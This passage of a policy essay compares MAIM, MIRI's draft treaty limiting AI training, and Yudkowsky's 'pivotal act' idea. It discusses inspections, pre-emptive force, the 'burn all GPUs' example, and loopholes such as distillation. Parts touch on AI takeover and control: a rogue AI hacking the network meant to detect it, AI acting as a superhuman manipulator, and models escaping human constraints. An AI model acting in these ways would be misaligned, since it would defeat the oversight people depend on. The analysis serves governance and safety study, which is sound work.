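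If both Council members agree, the host country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the warehouse and search any people and vehicles that leave it. The complaining country and the host must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council raises the number.

If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, such as hacking or air strikes.

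The procedure allows five days for an explanation and one for access, or six in total. On the draft's assumptions, 2,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little under six days, so the company could finish its model at about the time the inspectors arrived. A government with strong evidence could skip the request for an explanation and go straight to the Council. Even so, the procedure is too slow for sites with 10,000 chips or more, so the treaty depends on having already found those sites and placed inspectors there.

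The technician's position would be worse in China or the United States. One clause requires the technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity, but another requires it to pass everything it receives to both governments. The draft leaves open which clause takes precedence. The draft permits anonymous reports, which would be safer, but a secret project may have so few staff that the details of a report identify its author.

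### When the suspect has a veto

If the warehouse is in China or the United States, that country can block the procedure at the Council, because challenge inspections and sanctions need the consent of both members. Even if it eventually agreed to an inspection, it would have heard about the request before the 24 hours began.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the convention's most useful rule. Under that rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

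The United States and China are the two countries most able to build ASI, but the treaty would give the Council its strongest control over countries that are far behind them.

Most of the checking does not depend on challenge inspections, which limits the damage a veto can do. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, with access to all of the technical body's information, and each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. Permanent inspectors would already be at the large sites. Refusing a challenge inspection would also give the other side weak evidence of a violation, though a government might have ordinary military reasons to keep foreigners out of a building.

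If China refused to open the warehouse, the United States would have to either attack on suspicion or do nothing and look weak. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, found the same dilemma in MAIM. The treaty would not eliminate this dilemma between the United States and China, its two leading members, but it should make it rarer, because each side would know far more about the other than it does now.

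A real treaty could do better by giving each of the two countries the right to inspect the other a fixed number of times a year without a vote. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on roughly that basis, though only at declared bases and facilities. The draft's limit of 20 would already guard against harassment. But hidden chips could be anywhere, so each government would have to give the other's inspectors the right to enter almost any building in the country.

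### Acting before the Council does

Article XII has the opposite problem. It allows any single member to sabotage, seize or bomb a forbidden AI project, even in a country that hasn't joined the treaty, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. The acting government needs "credible evidence" that someone is working towards ASI in violation of the treaty, or is about to, but it assesses that evidence itself.

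The threshold for a Protective Action is lower than it first appears, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build ASI. A secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, would therefore qualify. Banned research might also qualify, because Article VIII is on the list of violations that can justify a Protective Action. The action must still be necessary and proportionate. An air strike on a university seems very unlikely to pass that test, but the draft does not explicitly rule it out.

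Scher and colleagues make force a last resort. Except in emergencies, a government must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. It must publish a statement giving the target, the reason and the conditions for stopping, and it must stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

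The public statement improves on MAIM, under which the victim of covert sabotage may not know who did it or why. The review is weaker. The Council can punish the attacker if it decides that an attack was unnecessary or badly aimed, but that decision also needs the agreement of both members, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. The promise not to retaliate covers only justified attacks, so a country that has just lost a data centre could decide that the attack was unjustified and retaliate.

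Most treaties leave all this out. Scher and colleagues include it because they think a would-be violator should know what to expect, and because written conditions may restrain governments that would act anyway. They set a short timetable for settling disputes partly so that members will wait for a ruling. MIRI describes the treaty as a way to avoid military conflict by giving frightened states something else to do first. That is plausible when a dispute builds up over months. But if a member believes a large training run will finish tomorrow, the emergency exception applies, and the most alarmed member decides whether to act.

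### Would it count as self-defence?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves. The treaty's Article XII relies on the self-defence exception, which is in Article 51 of the Charter. Scher and colleagues read this exception to mean that states may have to act pre-emptively, because ASI would threaten everyone and might arrive too fast for a later response.

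The words of Article 51 are narrower. They protect self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some international lawyers take that literally. Many others accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. They often cite the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote after a border incident with Britain that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Far fewer accept force against a danger that is still developing. *A More Secure World* (2004), the report of a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, concluded that states should take such dangers to the Security Council rather than act alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

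The best argument for Article XII comes from lawyers who judge imminence by whether a state is about to lose its chance to defend itself, rather than by how soon the attack will come. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a state could act when it had its last chance to defend itself effectively. If nobody can stop an ASI once it exists, that last chance comes before anyone has built it. But the same experts required that the other side be clearly committed to an armed attack. A company that trains a forbidden model usually intends no attack, and the danger is that it will accidentally lose control of the model.

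The historical precedents do little to show that such attacks are legal either, though they show that governments sometimes carry them out. Yudkowsky's precedent was Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

Members could strengthen the legal case for enforcement against one another by consenting in advance to certain actions on their own territory, such as the remote shutdown of chips, but they cannot consent for a country outside the treaty. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, so members could not make an unlawful strike on an outsider lawful by agreeing to it among themselves. Authorisation from the Security Council would make such a strike lawful, but the United States and China both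 have vetoes there too, so authorisation would again depend on the two of them.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government had accepted anything like this. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) called a trusted verification system one of the most important ways to reduce the risks, but the main official initiatives of late 2026 were much more modest.

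The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. The commitments do not include a cap on training, though an auditor might one day check compliance with such a cap. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

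On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) listed the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list did not include a limit on the size of training runs. The independent checks could be a step towards verification, depending on what they check.

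Chinese officials sounded more worried than before. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation on AI and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. The agency's plan covers domestic regulation and does not offer to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

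Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path to their treaty. First, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration renouncing certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then start tracking their own chips and researching verification methods, well before either agreed to a limit. The American, British and Chinese initiatives of late 2026 were separate, and none was that joint declaration.

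## What would a pivotal act prevent, and who would carry it out?

Advocates of a pivotal act do not expect governments to agree on a treaty in time. Instead, someone would use a very capable AI to take away what everyone else needs to build a rival AGI. The act would have no signed text, members or inspectors, and would restrict people only by making some things impossible.

### What counts as pivotal

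In 2015, Yudkowsky defined a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition appears in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website that hosted many of his explanations. He asked readers not to stretch the term, because almost anything can be argued to matter to the distant future. For example, a researcher who wants funding might write about robotic lorries putting drivers out of work, because such a paper is easy to finish. The researcher could then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI.

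He compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. The game ends when an ace is dealt, and a red ace is a good outcome while a black one is a catastrophe. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that improved the odds of a good outcome by a single percentage point, from 50% to 51%, would be well worth having, but he would not call it pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal either.

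Arbital lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as not pivotal. Both would be great achievements, but neither would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Until November 2021, the definition of a pivotal event also included events that destroy the world. This confused discussions of how hard a pivotal act would be, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. An editor then changed the entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that the term covers only good events that settle the outcome or greatly improve the odds. The term can still be obscure to outsiders. For example, one person with a personal wiki, in an entry also called *Pivotal act*, guesses that such an act lets a single entity take over the world or stop others from doing so, and asks whether destroying the world would count.

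People also disagree about whether delaying AGI counts as a pivotal act. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that some people use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A defender of the concept replied that delay can count if somebody has a plan for using the extra time. If a second plan would save the world provided that humanity survived for six years after the first AGI, an act that gave humanity those six years would be enough.

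Yudkowsky gave a similar example, in which an AI copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers that run them 10,000 times as fast, giving them more than a year to think for every hour that passes outside. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but he counts the act as pivotal because it would greatly improve their chances. Whether a ten-year halt is pivotal therefore depends on how long it takes to solve alignment, which nobody knows.

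### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips on which most developers train AI). He offers this as an illustration and says he would not actually do it. The AI would have to find GPUs all over the world without hurting anybody, which makes the task needlessly hard to do safely. In 2021 he had an easier act in mind but did not say what it was, because he thought any act that worked would be politically unacceptable. Using an example he does not defend lets him discuss how powerful an AI would have to be without justifying a real plan.

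In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his long list of reasons for pessimism, he also uses the example to test ideas for aligning AI, asking whether each would work on an AI able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He thinks many fail because the AI they describe would be either too weak for the job or too hard to align.

A pivotal act that burned every GPU once would remove only the ones that exist. In one version from the 2021 discussions, the AI would also prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, which would amount to a rule binding every person and government in the world. MIRI's draft treaty is less strict. It lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without supervision and allows much larger clusters under inspection. The one-GPU rule doesn't allow larger clusters even under inspection, so it would stop a weather service as well as an AI company from using one.

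Anyone planning a pivotal act has good reason to keep it secret until it is over, so other developers would not learn of the rule it imposes in time to avoid the act by obeying. By contrast, a state that relies on deterrence has to make its threat known, and governments publish their treaties.

### How soon would rivals catch up?

Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act because he expects other developers to catch up soon after the first one builds AGI. In 2021 he expected that, at best, only a very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years. In *AGI Ruin* he guessed that two years after the leader became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A careful developer would therefore have to stop the next one from causing a disaster, as well as avoid causing one itself.

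Most estimates by MIRI and other analysts put China months behind the United States. An intelligence recursion could make the leader far more capable, but it would not delay when a rival could start its own. A rival six months behind would still reach the leader's starting point six months later.

The deadline matters only if some of the later developers would lose control of what they built. If the first group found an easy way to align AI, it could share the method with the others. A critic of the concept of pivotal acts, commenting on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, thought it more likely than not that developers would increasingly pursue parts of alignment for their own reasons, such as better performance, but did not claim that this would be enough. Yudkowsky thinks that simple, robust methods probably exist but that nobody is on course to find them in time.

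### Could governments act first?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, suggested gentler ways to use an early AGI. It might produce evidence of the danger so compelling that world leaders would restrict AI. Or it might help monitor AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could cooperate without either fearing that the other was secretly racing.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to persuade leaders so reliably would be a superhuman manipulator, which is about the worst kind of AI to try to align. He thought any monitoring that countries would accept would be too weak to work. He also asked why, if effective monitoring were possible, people should wait for an AI to bring it about.

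They also disagreed about how much effort governments would need to make. Ngo guessed that keeping every country except the United States and China from leading in AI would take about as much effort as banning chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought it would take an effort closer to that of a world war. People found chemical weapons horrible and hardly anyone made money from them, whereas many American allies profit from AI. Carl Shulman, another participant, agreed that AI would be much harder to ban, and added that the Soviet Union had built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing the ban. But he also pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single supply chain, which would make AI easier to control, and Yudkowsky became slightly less pessimistic. Ngo ended up less optimistic about governments than at the start.

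The events of late 2026 mostly support Yudkowsky here, since several governments were worried about AI but none had agreed to limit training. This doesn't show that they never will, and his argument holds only if they are too late, not just slow. If AGI takes another ten years, they may still agree in time.

### One task for a general AI

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI would be easier to align if it had to do only one large task. On Arbital, he wrote that the central question about limited AI is which act would save the world and still let people build a much safer AI than one that does everything. An AI that does nothing useful, such as his example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, is easy to make safe.

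Ngo suggested making alignment research the AI's only task. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than an engineering task, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He wanted an AI that avoided thinking about nearly every dangerous subject except the one it needed.

The limit would apply to the AI's purpose, because he did not think anyone could limit its abilities as neatly. A system that learns to drive red cars well can also drive blue ones. Similarly, an AI able to carry out a pivotal act could also kill everyone, and its makers would have to ensure that it did not. He compared such an AI to a nuclear reactor core that melts down unless its safety features keep working. The makers also could not practise, because people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs even if it did no other harm.

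Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still a long way from AGI. By late 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and people were still in control, roughly as he expected. This doesn't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that an AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, and he thought inventing powerful new technology was a different kind of problem. Claude, which writes that code and leads some of the company's research, is also a general-purpose model, which supports Yudkowsky's case.

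### Why not something milder?

The best-known step in Yudkowsky's argument is that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not carry out a pivotal act. He argues that people cannot stop every dangerous AI project without help from AI, because other actors of roughly equal strength would resist. An AI that could overcome that resistance would have to come up with things people are not close to working out themselves, so it would be dangerous if anything went wrong with it. A weak AI might improve public debate by posting well-argued comments online, but that would not stop a careless company from building AGI six months later.

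This leaves out tasks that people understand but cannot afford to do on a large enough scale. Thousands of copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could repair insecure software or check the records of every data centre without inventing anything. Yudkowsky can answer that a shortage of labour is not the main obstacle, because a government that refuses to admit inspectors will refuse however many there are. That seems right about a determined opponent, but less convincing about governments that would accept inspections if they were cheap and protected the governments' secrets. Verification researchers are trying to make such inspections possible. Cheap verification could help bring about a pivotal agreement, though it would not be pivotal by itself.

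Some people object to looking for a single decisive act. The critic who expected developers to want alignment compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Heroic firefighters may occasionally save a plant, but most of its safety comes from layers of protection that keep small failures from spreading. The critic also said that the search for pivotal acts pushes people towards dramatic plans. A defender replied that AGI has no precedent, so we can learn little about it from how rare heroic rescues have been. Layers of protection work well when operators can survive a failure and learn from it, but Yudkowsky believes they could not do so with a sufficiently powerful AI. This disagreement probably matters more than the one about heroic rescues.

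### Critch's objections

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch agrees that no weak pivotal act exists but draws the opposite conclusion. Critch argues that if any act strong enough to work is unsafe for a single actor to attempt, nobody should encourage a single actor to attempt it.

Critch is concerned about planning a pivotal act as well as carrying one out. If a company plans to burn other people's GPUs, its rivals will fear that it is about to destroy the world by mistake. They will become more desperate to get AGI first and perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own. He also thinks that a company acting alone would create more dangerous relations between AI companies and armed forces than a shared effort would.

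To carry out the plan, the company would also need staff willing to break property laws and cross national borders for what they saw as the greater good. Critch points out that the chief executive would have reason to be nervous about such staff, because an employee might copy the AI onto a thumb drive and use it against the company. In 2022 he was glad that no successful AGI company was planning to carry out a pivotal act, at least not alone.

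Critch also argues that the intention to carry out a pivotal act may prevent it from ever happening. This objection applies even for a believer in Yudkowsky's argument, who could accept frightened rivals and nervous executives if the alternative is that everyone dies. Secrecy would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a company large enough to build AGI first has thousands of employees, and foreign intelligence services already watch such companies. Rivals may also suspect a company of planning a pivotal act when it has no such plan. A frightened competitor could read Amodei's remark about turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage as a hint of a similar plan.

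### Could many actors do it together?

Critch still wants the world to change course. He distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a world that has become much safer, from a pivotal act by one person, institution or AI. His example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is far more secure and a network of devices can physically shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. One company could impose this on the world, or several companies and states could each design, build or install part of it, which he calls a pivotal process. A pivotal process would be harder to coordinate, but it could proceed in pieces and would alarm people less. He does not predict that it would succeed.

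Yudkowsky answered that Critch's example was less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary pivotal acts are.

Other readers objected that if the devices were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI was in China, switching the equipment off would mean attacking another country, possibly because of a false alarm. They also said the software that looks for rogue AIs would have to be complicated, so a clever AI might hack it and stop the alarm from sounding.

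Yudkowsky is right that a shared system may need as much monitoring and force as one that a single company imposes, but it matters who has agreed to it. If twenty countries install the devices themselves, most of the force falls on the few that refuse, and any of the twenty can object before the system is finished. MIRI's draft treaty sets out this kind of process in much more detail and answers most of Yudkowsky's questions, including the one about violence. However, it depends on the political agreement that he considered impossible in 2021.

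### What happens when people rebuild?

In the 2021 discussions, one participant suggested bombing every factory that makes advanced chips. Another objected that this would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation and face the same danger again. The first thought that even ten extra years would count as pivotal if the alternative was death within two, since researchers would have at least five times as long to solve alignment.

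Such destruction may gain about ten years at most. Shulman guessed that if the world lost ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, others would need more than two years to replace it but no more than ten.

Better methods could shorten the delay. Suppose rebuilding takes five years and the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as MIRI assumes. Developers would then need only 1/3⁵, or 1/243, as much. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could train it in nine days, so the first small batch of new chips would be enough. Progress would probably be slower than this without GPUs, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but it would not stop.

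The group that carried out the act would have to keep enforcing it. It would need to watch chip factories and decide what counts as a GPU. Ordinary processors can do the same calculations less efficiently, and chip designers would try to work out which features got chips destroyed and avoid them. So the list of forbidden hardware would grow, and hospitals and scientists would ask for exceptions. Before long the group would also have to consider restricting research. The draft treaty gives roughly these jobs to its Council and technical staff, so the group would be doing a government's work even if it didn't want to govern.

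Defenders of the GPU example agreed that further steps might be necessary, and said that anyone with such a powerful AI could take them. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for giving the AI a limited task. An AI that polices the world's factories indefinitely, while people try to deceive it, has a much broader job than one that acts once and stops, and it would have to remain aligned throughout.

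### Who would carry it out?

Yudkowsky did not know who could realistically carry out a pivotal act, even if alignment were solved. In 2021 he doubted that the owner of any big AI laboratory, or its local government, would knowingly go along with one. He found it easier, though still hard, to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. Another participant expected the authorities to arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as it acted. Singapore would offer little protection, because many larger countries would be tempted to take the AI by force.

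Advocates propose a pivotal act partly because they do not expect governments to cooperate. But the group that carried one out would need at least one powerful government to protect it or leave it alone, unless it used its AI to defend itself. That AI would have to be able to fight states as well as destroy chips, and would presumably be even harder to align.

People working on a national project would not risk arrest, at least at home. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project to build AGI first, but did not call for stopping everyone else afterwards. The "US National Project" that Barnett and Scher warn against includes that step.

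Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case for a government project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so democracies had to have it before authoritarian states did. He also argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down for safety work at the most dangerous stage, and that it could then offer China and others a share of the benefits if they gave up their own attempts. That would be a gentler pivotal act than burning their chips, although countries that accepted would do so partly for fear of what might happen if they refused.

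A government can protect its laboratories better than a private company can, and it has legal authority over its own territory. It also already has an army, so it would need less from its AI. These advantages matter if someone is going to win the race anyway.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of plan a monopoly strategy and reject it. Their main objection, which also motivates MAIM, is that rivals would be in danger whether or not the owner kept control of its AI. They compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Such a project is the clearest case for sabotage under MAIM, and MIRI's treaty would forbid it.

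They are more convincing about the danger of war than about the project's chances of success. Sabotage that works only half the time may not stop a government that badly wants a monopoly, and a country that gets through the attacks could still win. Aschenbrenner's offer has a different weakness, which is that China would have to give up its own project in return for promises the United States could soon break without consequences. China would have more reason to accept if it could inspect the American project and halt it if the United States broke its promises, but then the United States would no longer have a monopoly.

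The nuclear precedent suggests that a government might not use a monopoly if it had one. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. The American government instead proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The parallel with superintelligence is not close, because the United States had few bombs in those years and could not have been sure of disarming the Soviet Union. Even so, a country that won a race to AGI could also hesitate, for moral and political reasons, until others caught up.

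### What Yudkowsky and MIRI want now

Yudkowsky and MIRI now ask governments to stop development of more powerful AI. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium in TIME in 2023, and MIRI was still promoting its draft treaty in 2026. Neither is publicly asking an AI company or a government to race ahead and carry out a pivotal act.

One likely reason is that a pivotal act needs an AI that is at least roughly aligned. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that could carry out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nobody was on course to achieve even this, so a plan that relied on it had little chance of working.

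He has not become optimistic about governments either. *Seth Herd's Shortform* gives an outsider's account of MIRI's reasoning. Herd says MIRI's staff put the chance of catastrophe at around 99% and think their campaign to stop AGI research will probably fail, but still consider it the least hopeless option. He adds that almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the risk puts it lower. Someone who accepted a lower estimate might prefer audits or a looser cap to a halt, and would have much less reason to consider a pivotal act.

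The treaty might still lead to what Yudkowsky originally hoped for. Arbital lists a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline pivotal event, and the treaty would create something similar for AI alone. Like any other delay, the treaty would need a second plan. The same list includes making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive, so that they can solve alignment. This would not require AGI, but it might take decades, and the treaty would have to last that long.

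## How would each proposal treat the same activity?

The seven questions used to describe the Threshold Test Ban Treaty also apply to the three proposals. The pivotal act here is Yudkowsky's usual example, an AI burning all GPUs.

| Question | MAIM | Draft treaty | Pivotal act (GPU example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid? | Bids for strategic monopoly, a hurried intelligence recursion by one state, and fortified data centres | Training above set limits, unmonitored clusters of AI chips, and research that brings ASI closer | Nothing in writing; it destroys the chips other developers need |
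| Whom does it bind? | Great powers; separate rules keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and small pariah states | Member countries, which may also act against outsiders | Everyone, without asking them |
| Where does the line fall? | Wherever a rival finds the risk unacceptable | At 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model, 10²³ for further training, and 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster | At any GPU or, in one version, at two networked GPUs |
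| How would anyone notice a breach? | Spying, perhaps with inspections later | Chip registers, inspectors, spying and whistleblowers | The AI or its owners would have to watch for new chips |
| Who responds? | Any state that feels threatened | The United States and China jointly, or any member that takes a Protective Action | Whoever controls the AI |
| With what? | Sabotage, rising to missile strikes and attacks outside AI | More monitoring, then sanctions, with force as a last resort | Destruction of the chips |
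| When does it end? | After some years, once states have a more stable arrangement | When developers can build ASI safely, perhaps in decades | At no set time |

The next table compares how the proposals would treat particular cases. A verdict marked "inferred" applies a proposal's rules or reasoning to a case its text does not settle. Every verdict on the pivotal act is inferred, because Yudkowsky gave an example rather than a set of rules.

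| Activity | MAIM | Draft treaty | Pivotal act (all inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a commercial model with 10²⁶ FLOP | Allowed (inferred) | Forbidden | Impossible |
| Thousands of copies of an existing model do AI research without human direction | Forbidden | Forbidden (inferred) | Impossible |
| A researcher publishes a method that cuts training compute sevenfold | Allowed (inferred) | Forbidden | Allowed |
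| A firm trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, using less than 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed (inferred) | Mostly allowed, with supervision above 10²² FLOP (inferred) | Impossible, or possible only on one GPU |
| A state builds a data centre hardened against attack | Forbidden, if states agree as the paper hopes | Allowed if inspectors can get in (inferred) | Building allowed, chips destroyed |
| A state outside the treaty gathers 1,000 H100-equivalents | Forbidden to pariah states; allowed to others (inferred) | Forbidden, though force might need more evidence (inferred) | Chips destroyed |

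### A commercial model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP

In 2025, only the largest training runs reached this size. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimated in mid-2025 that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about 6.4 × 10²⁵. It also gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

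Estimates of the computation used to train newer models are mostly guesswork. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's total supply of computing power that training its model Claude Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. That roughly fits the trend reported by Epoch AI (2026), in which the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is probably routine for a leading company now. The largest known data centre, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could finish such a run in about 19 hours at the speed the draft treaty assumes.

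The treaty clearly forbids the run, which is a hundred times its cap for new models. This applies even if the company only wants a better customer-service chatbot, because members assume that anyone who exceeds the cap without permission is trying to build ASI. The technical body could exempt a model for self-driving cars or medicine, but the cap is meant to prevent more capable general-purpose models. The company could keep selling its existing models.

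MAIM sets no limit in FLOP. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that only run consumer services, but this doesn't settle whether a company may train a new model. They suggest that in future inspections an AI could read a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was "creating new destabilizing models", so they evidently expect some training runs to be unacceptable. A commercial model about as good as its competitors is presumably fine, but one that left every foreign rival far behind might not be, even if the company had used the same number of FLOP.

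Burning all GPUs would stop the training and shut down the chatbots the company already sells. Other pivotal acts would be much milder. If an AI only copied the minds of fifty researchers so that they could work on alignment faster, the company could keep training in the meantime.

### Copies of an existing model that do AI research

This is MAIM's clearest case. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AIs with full autonomy, Hendrycks and Khoja write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". The absence of a large training run does not exempt the company, because this red line depends on who does the research, not on how many FLOP it takes.

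The treaty's training limits do not apply when a company sets its AIs to look for better training methods, since running a finished model leaves its parameters unchanged. The treaty's ban on research probably does cover this activity. Article VIII obliges members to prevent banned research by "any entity" in their territory, and the company is presumably conducting that research itself, though the draft does not state this explicitly.

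Enforcing the ban would be much harder. Inspectors who measure power or network traffic would see inference, which is permitted, and the copies could test small ideas in training runs below 10²² FLOP without permission. Scher and colleagues concede that checking whether someone is training a new AI is much easier than checking what an existing one is working on. They thought the problem manageable in August 2025 because models at the time did not obviously seem able to bring ASI much closer. A year later Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so that assumption looks out of date.

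If the technical body strictly applied its power to switch off chips it cannot verify, it could shut down ordinary chatbots along with the AI researchers, because the two look alike from outside. Inspectors could instead read samples of what the models were doing, much as AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues are unsure how well that would work. Foreign spies enforcing MAIM would also have difficulty telling the two apart, and they would have less access than inspectors.

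The copies could not run without chips, so burning all GPUs would stop them too. An act that destroyed only the chip factories would not stop them, at least until the existing chips wore out. By then the copies might have found methods that made the remaining chips far more useful.

### A method that cuts training compute sevenfold

Scher and colleagues justify their research ban with a very similar example, the transformer. Article VIII covers methods that "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop more capable general-purpose models. The only inference is that officials would class this method as banned rather than merely controlled, which would make publishing it illegal.

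The researcher may have found it by accident while doing legal work, such as drug discovery. Article IX requires each member to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, so an honest researcher could report it.

If the researcher published anyway, the treaty's limits would be too loose. Sixteen unsupervised H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but with the published research they could train an equally capable model in about 15 weeks. To keep the same protection, the technical body would have to use its emergency powers to lower the cap for new models to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

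MAIM's threats do not cover publication. Publishing gives the method to every country, so it does less to create a monopoly than secrecy does. A rival would have more reason to worry about a company that found the method, told nobody and used it in its next large run. MAIM is more stable if everyone has the method, whereas the treaty is meant to contain it.

MAIM's nonproliferation rules complicate this. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect sensitive research as well as model weights, and the new method, which cuts the computation needed for training to a seventh, might count as sensitive. They also want controls on chips, which they defend partly by citing a correlation of more than 95% between the computation used to train a model and its score on standard tests. The method would weaken those controls, because a terrorist group with 100 smuggled chips could use it to train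 a model that previously required 700.

Burning GPUs would not affect the paper. Its method would have no immediate use, but anyone who later rebuilt a few chips would get seven times as much out of them. To prevent that, the AI would have to watch what scientists write, which is much more intrusive than destroying hardware.

### A small model trained on a stronger model's outputs

In this technique, called distillation, the smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers and so gains abilities that took someone else far more computation to create.

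Training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers is a difficult test for any limit on compute. Article II of the draft defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters. Producing the answers doesn't change the stronger model's parameters, so the FLOP used to train that model and generate its answers do not count towards the smaller model's total. A firm could use answers from a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and still keep the smaller model's total at 10²⁴ FLOP.

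The treaty has no specific rule against this. Below 10²² FLOP, the firm could go ahead without telling anyone. Above that, officials would see the training data, notice where it came from and might refuse permission. If inspectors agreed, the firm could legally use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new model, but not to train a model that existed before the treaty, because the limit for those is 10²³ FLOP.

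This gap would be limited while the treaty held, because the best models to copy would be those that existed when it came into force, and a copy seldom surpasses its original overall. The longer governments waited to sign, the more capable those models would be. Distillation could also put dangerous abilities into models small enough to run on chips that nobody supervises.

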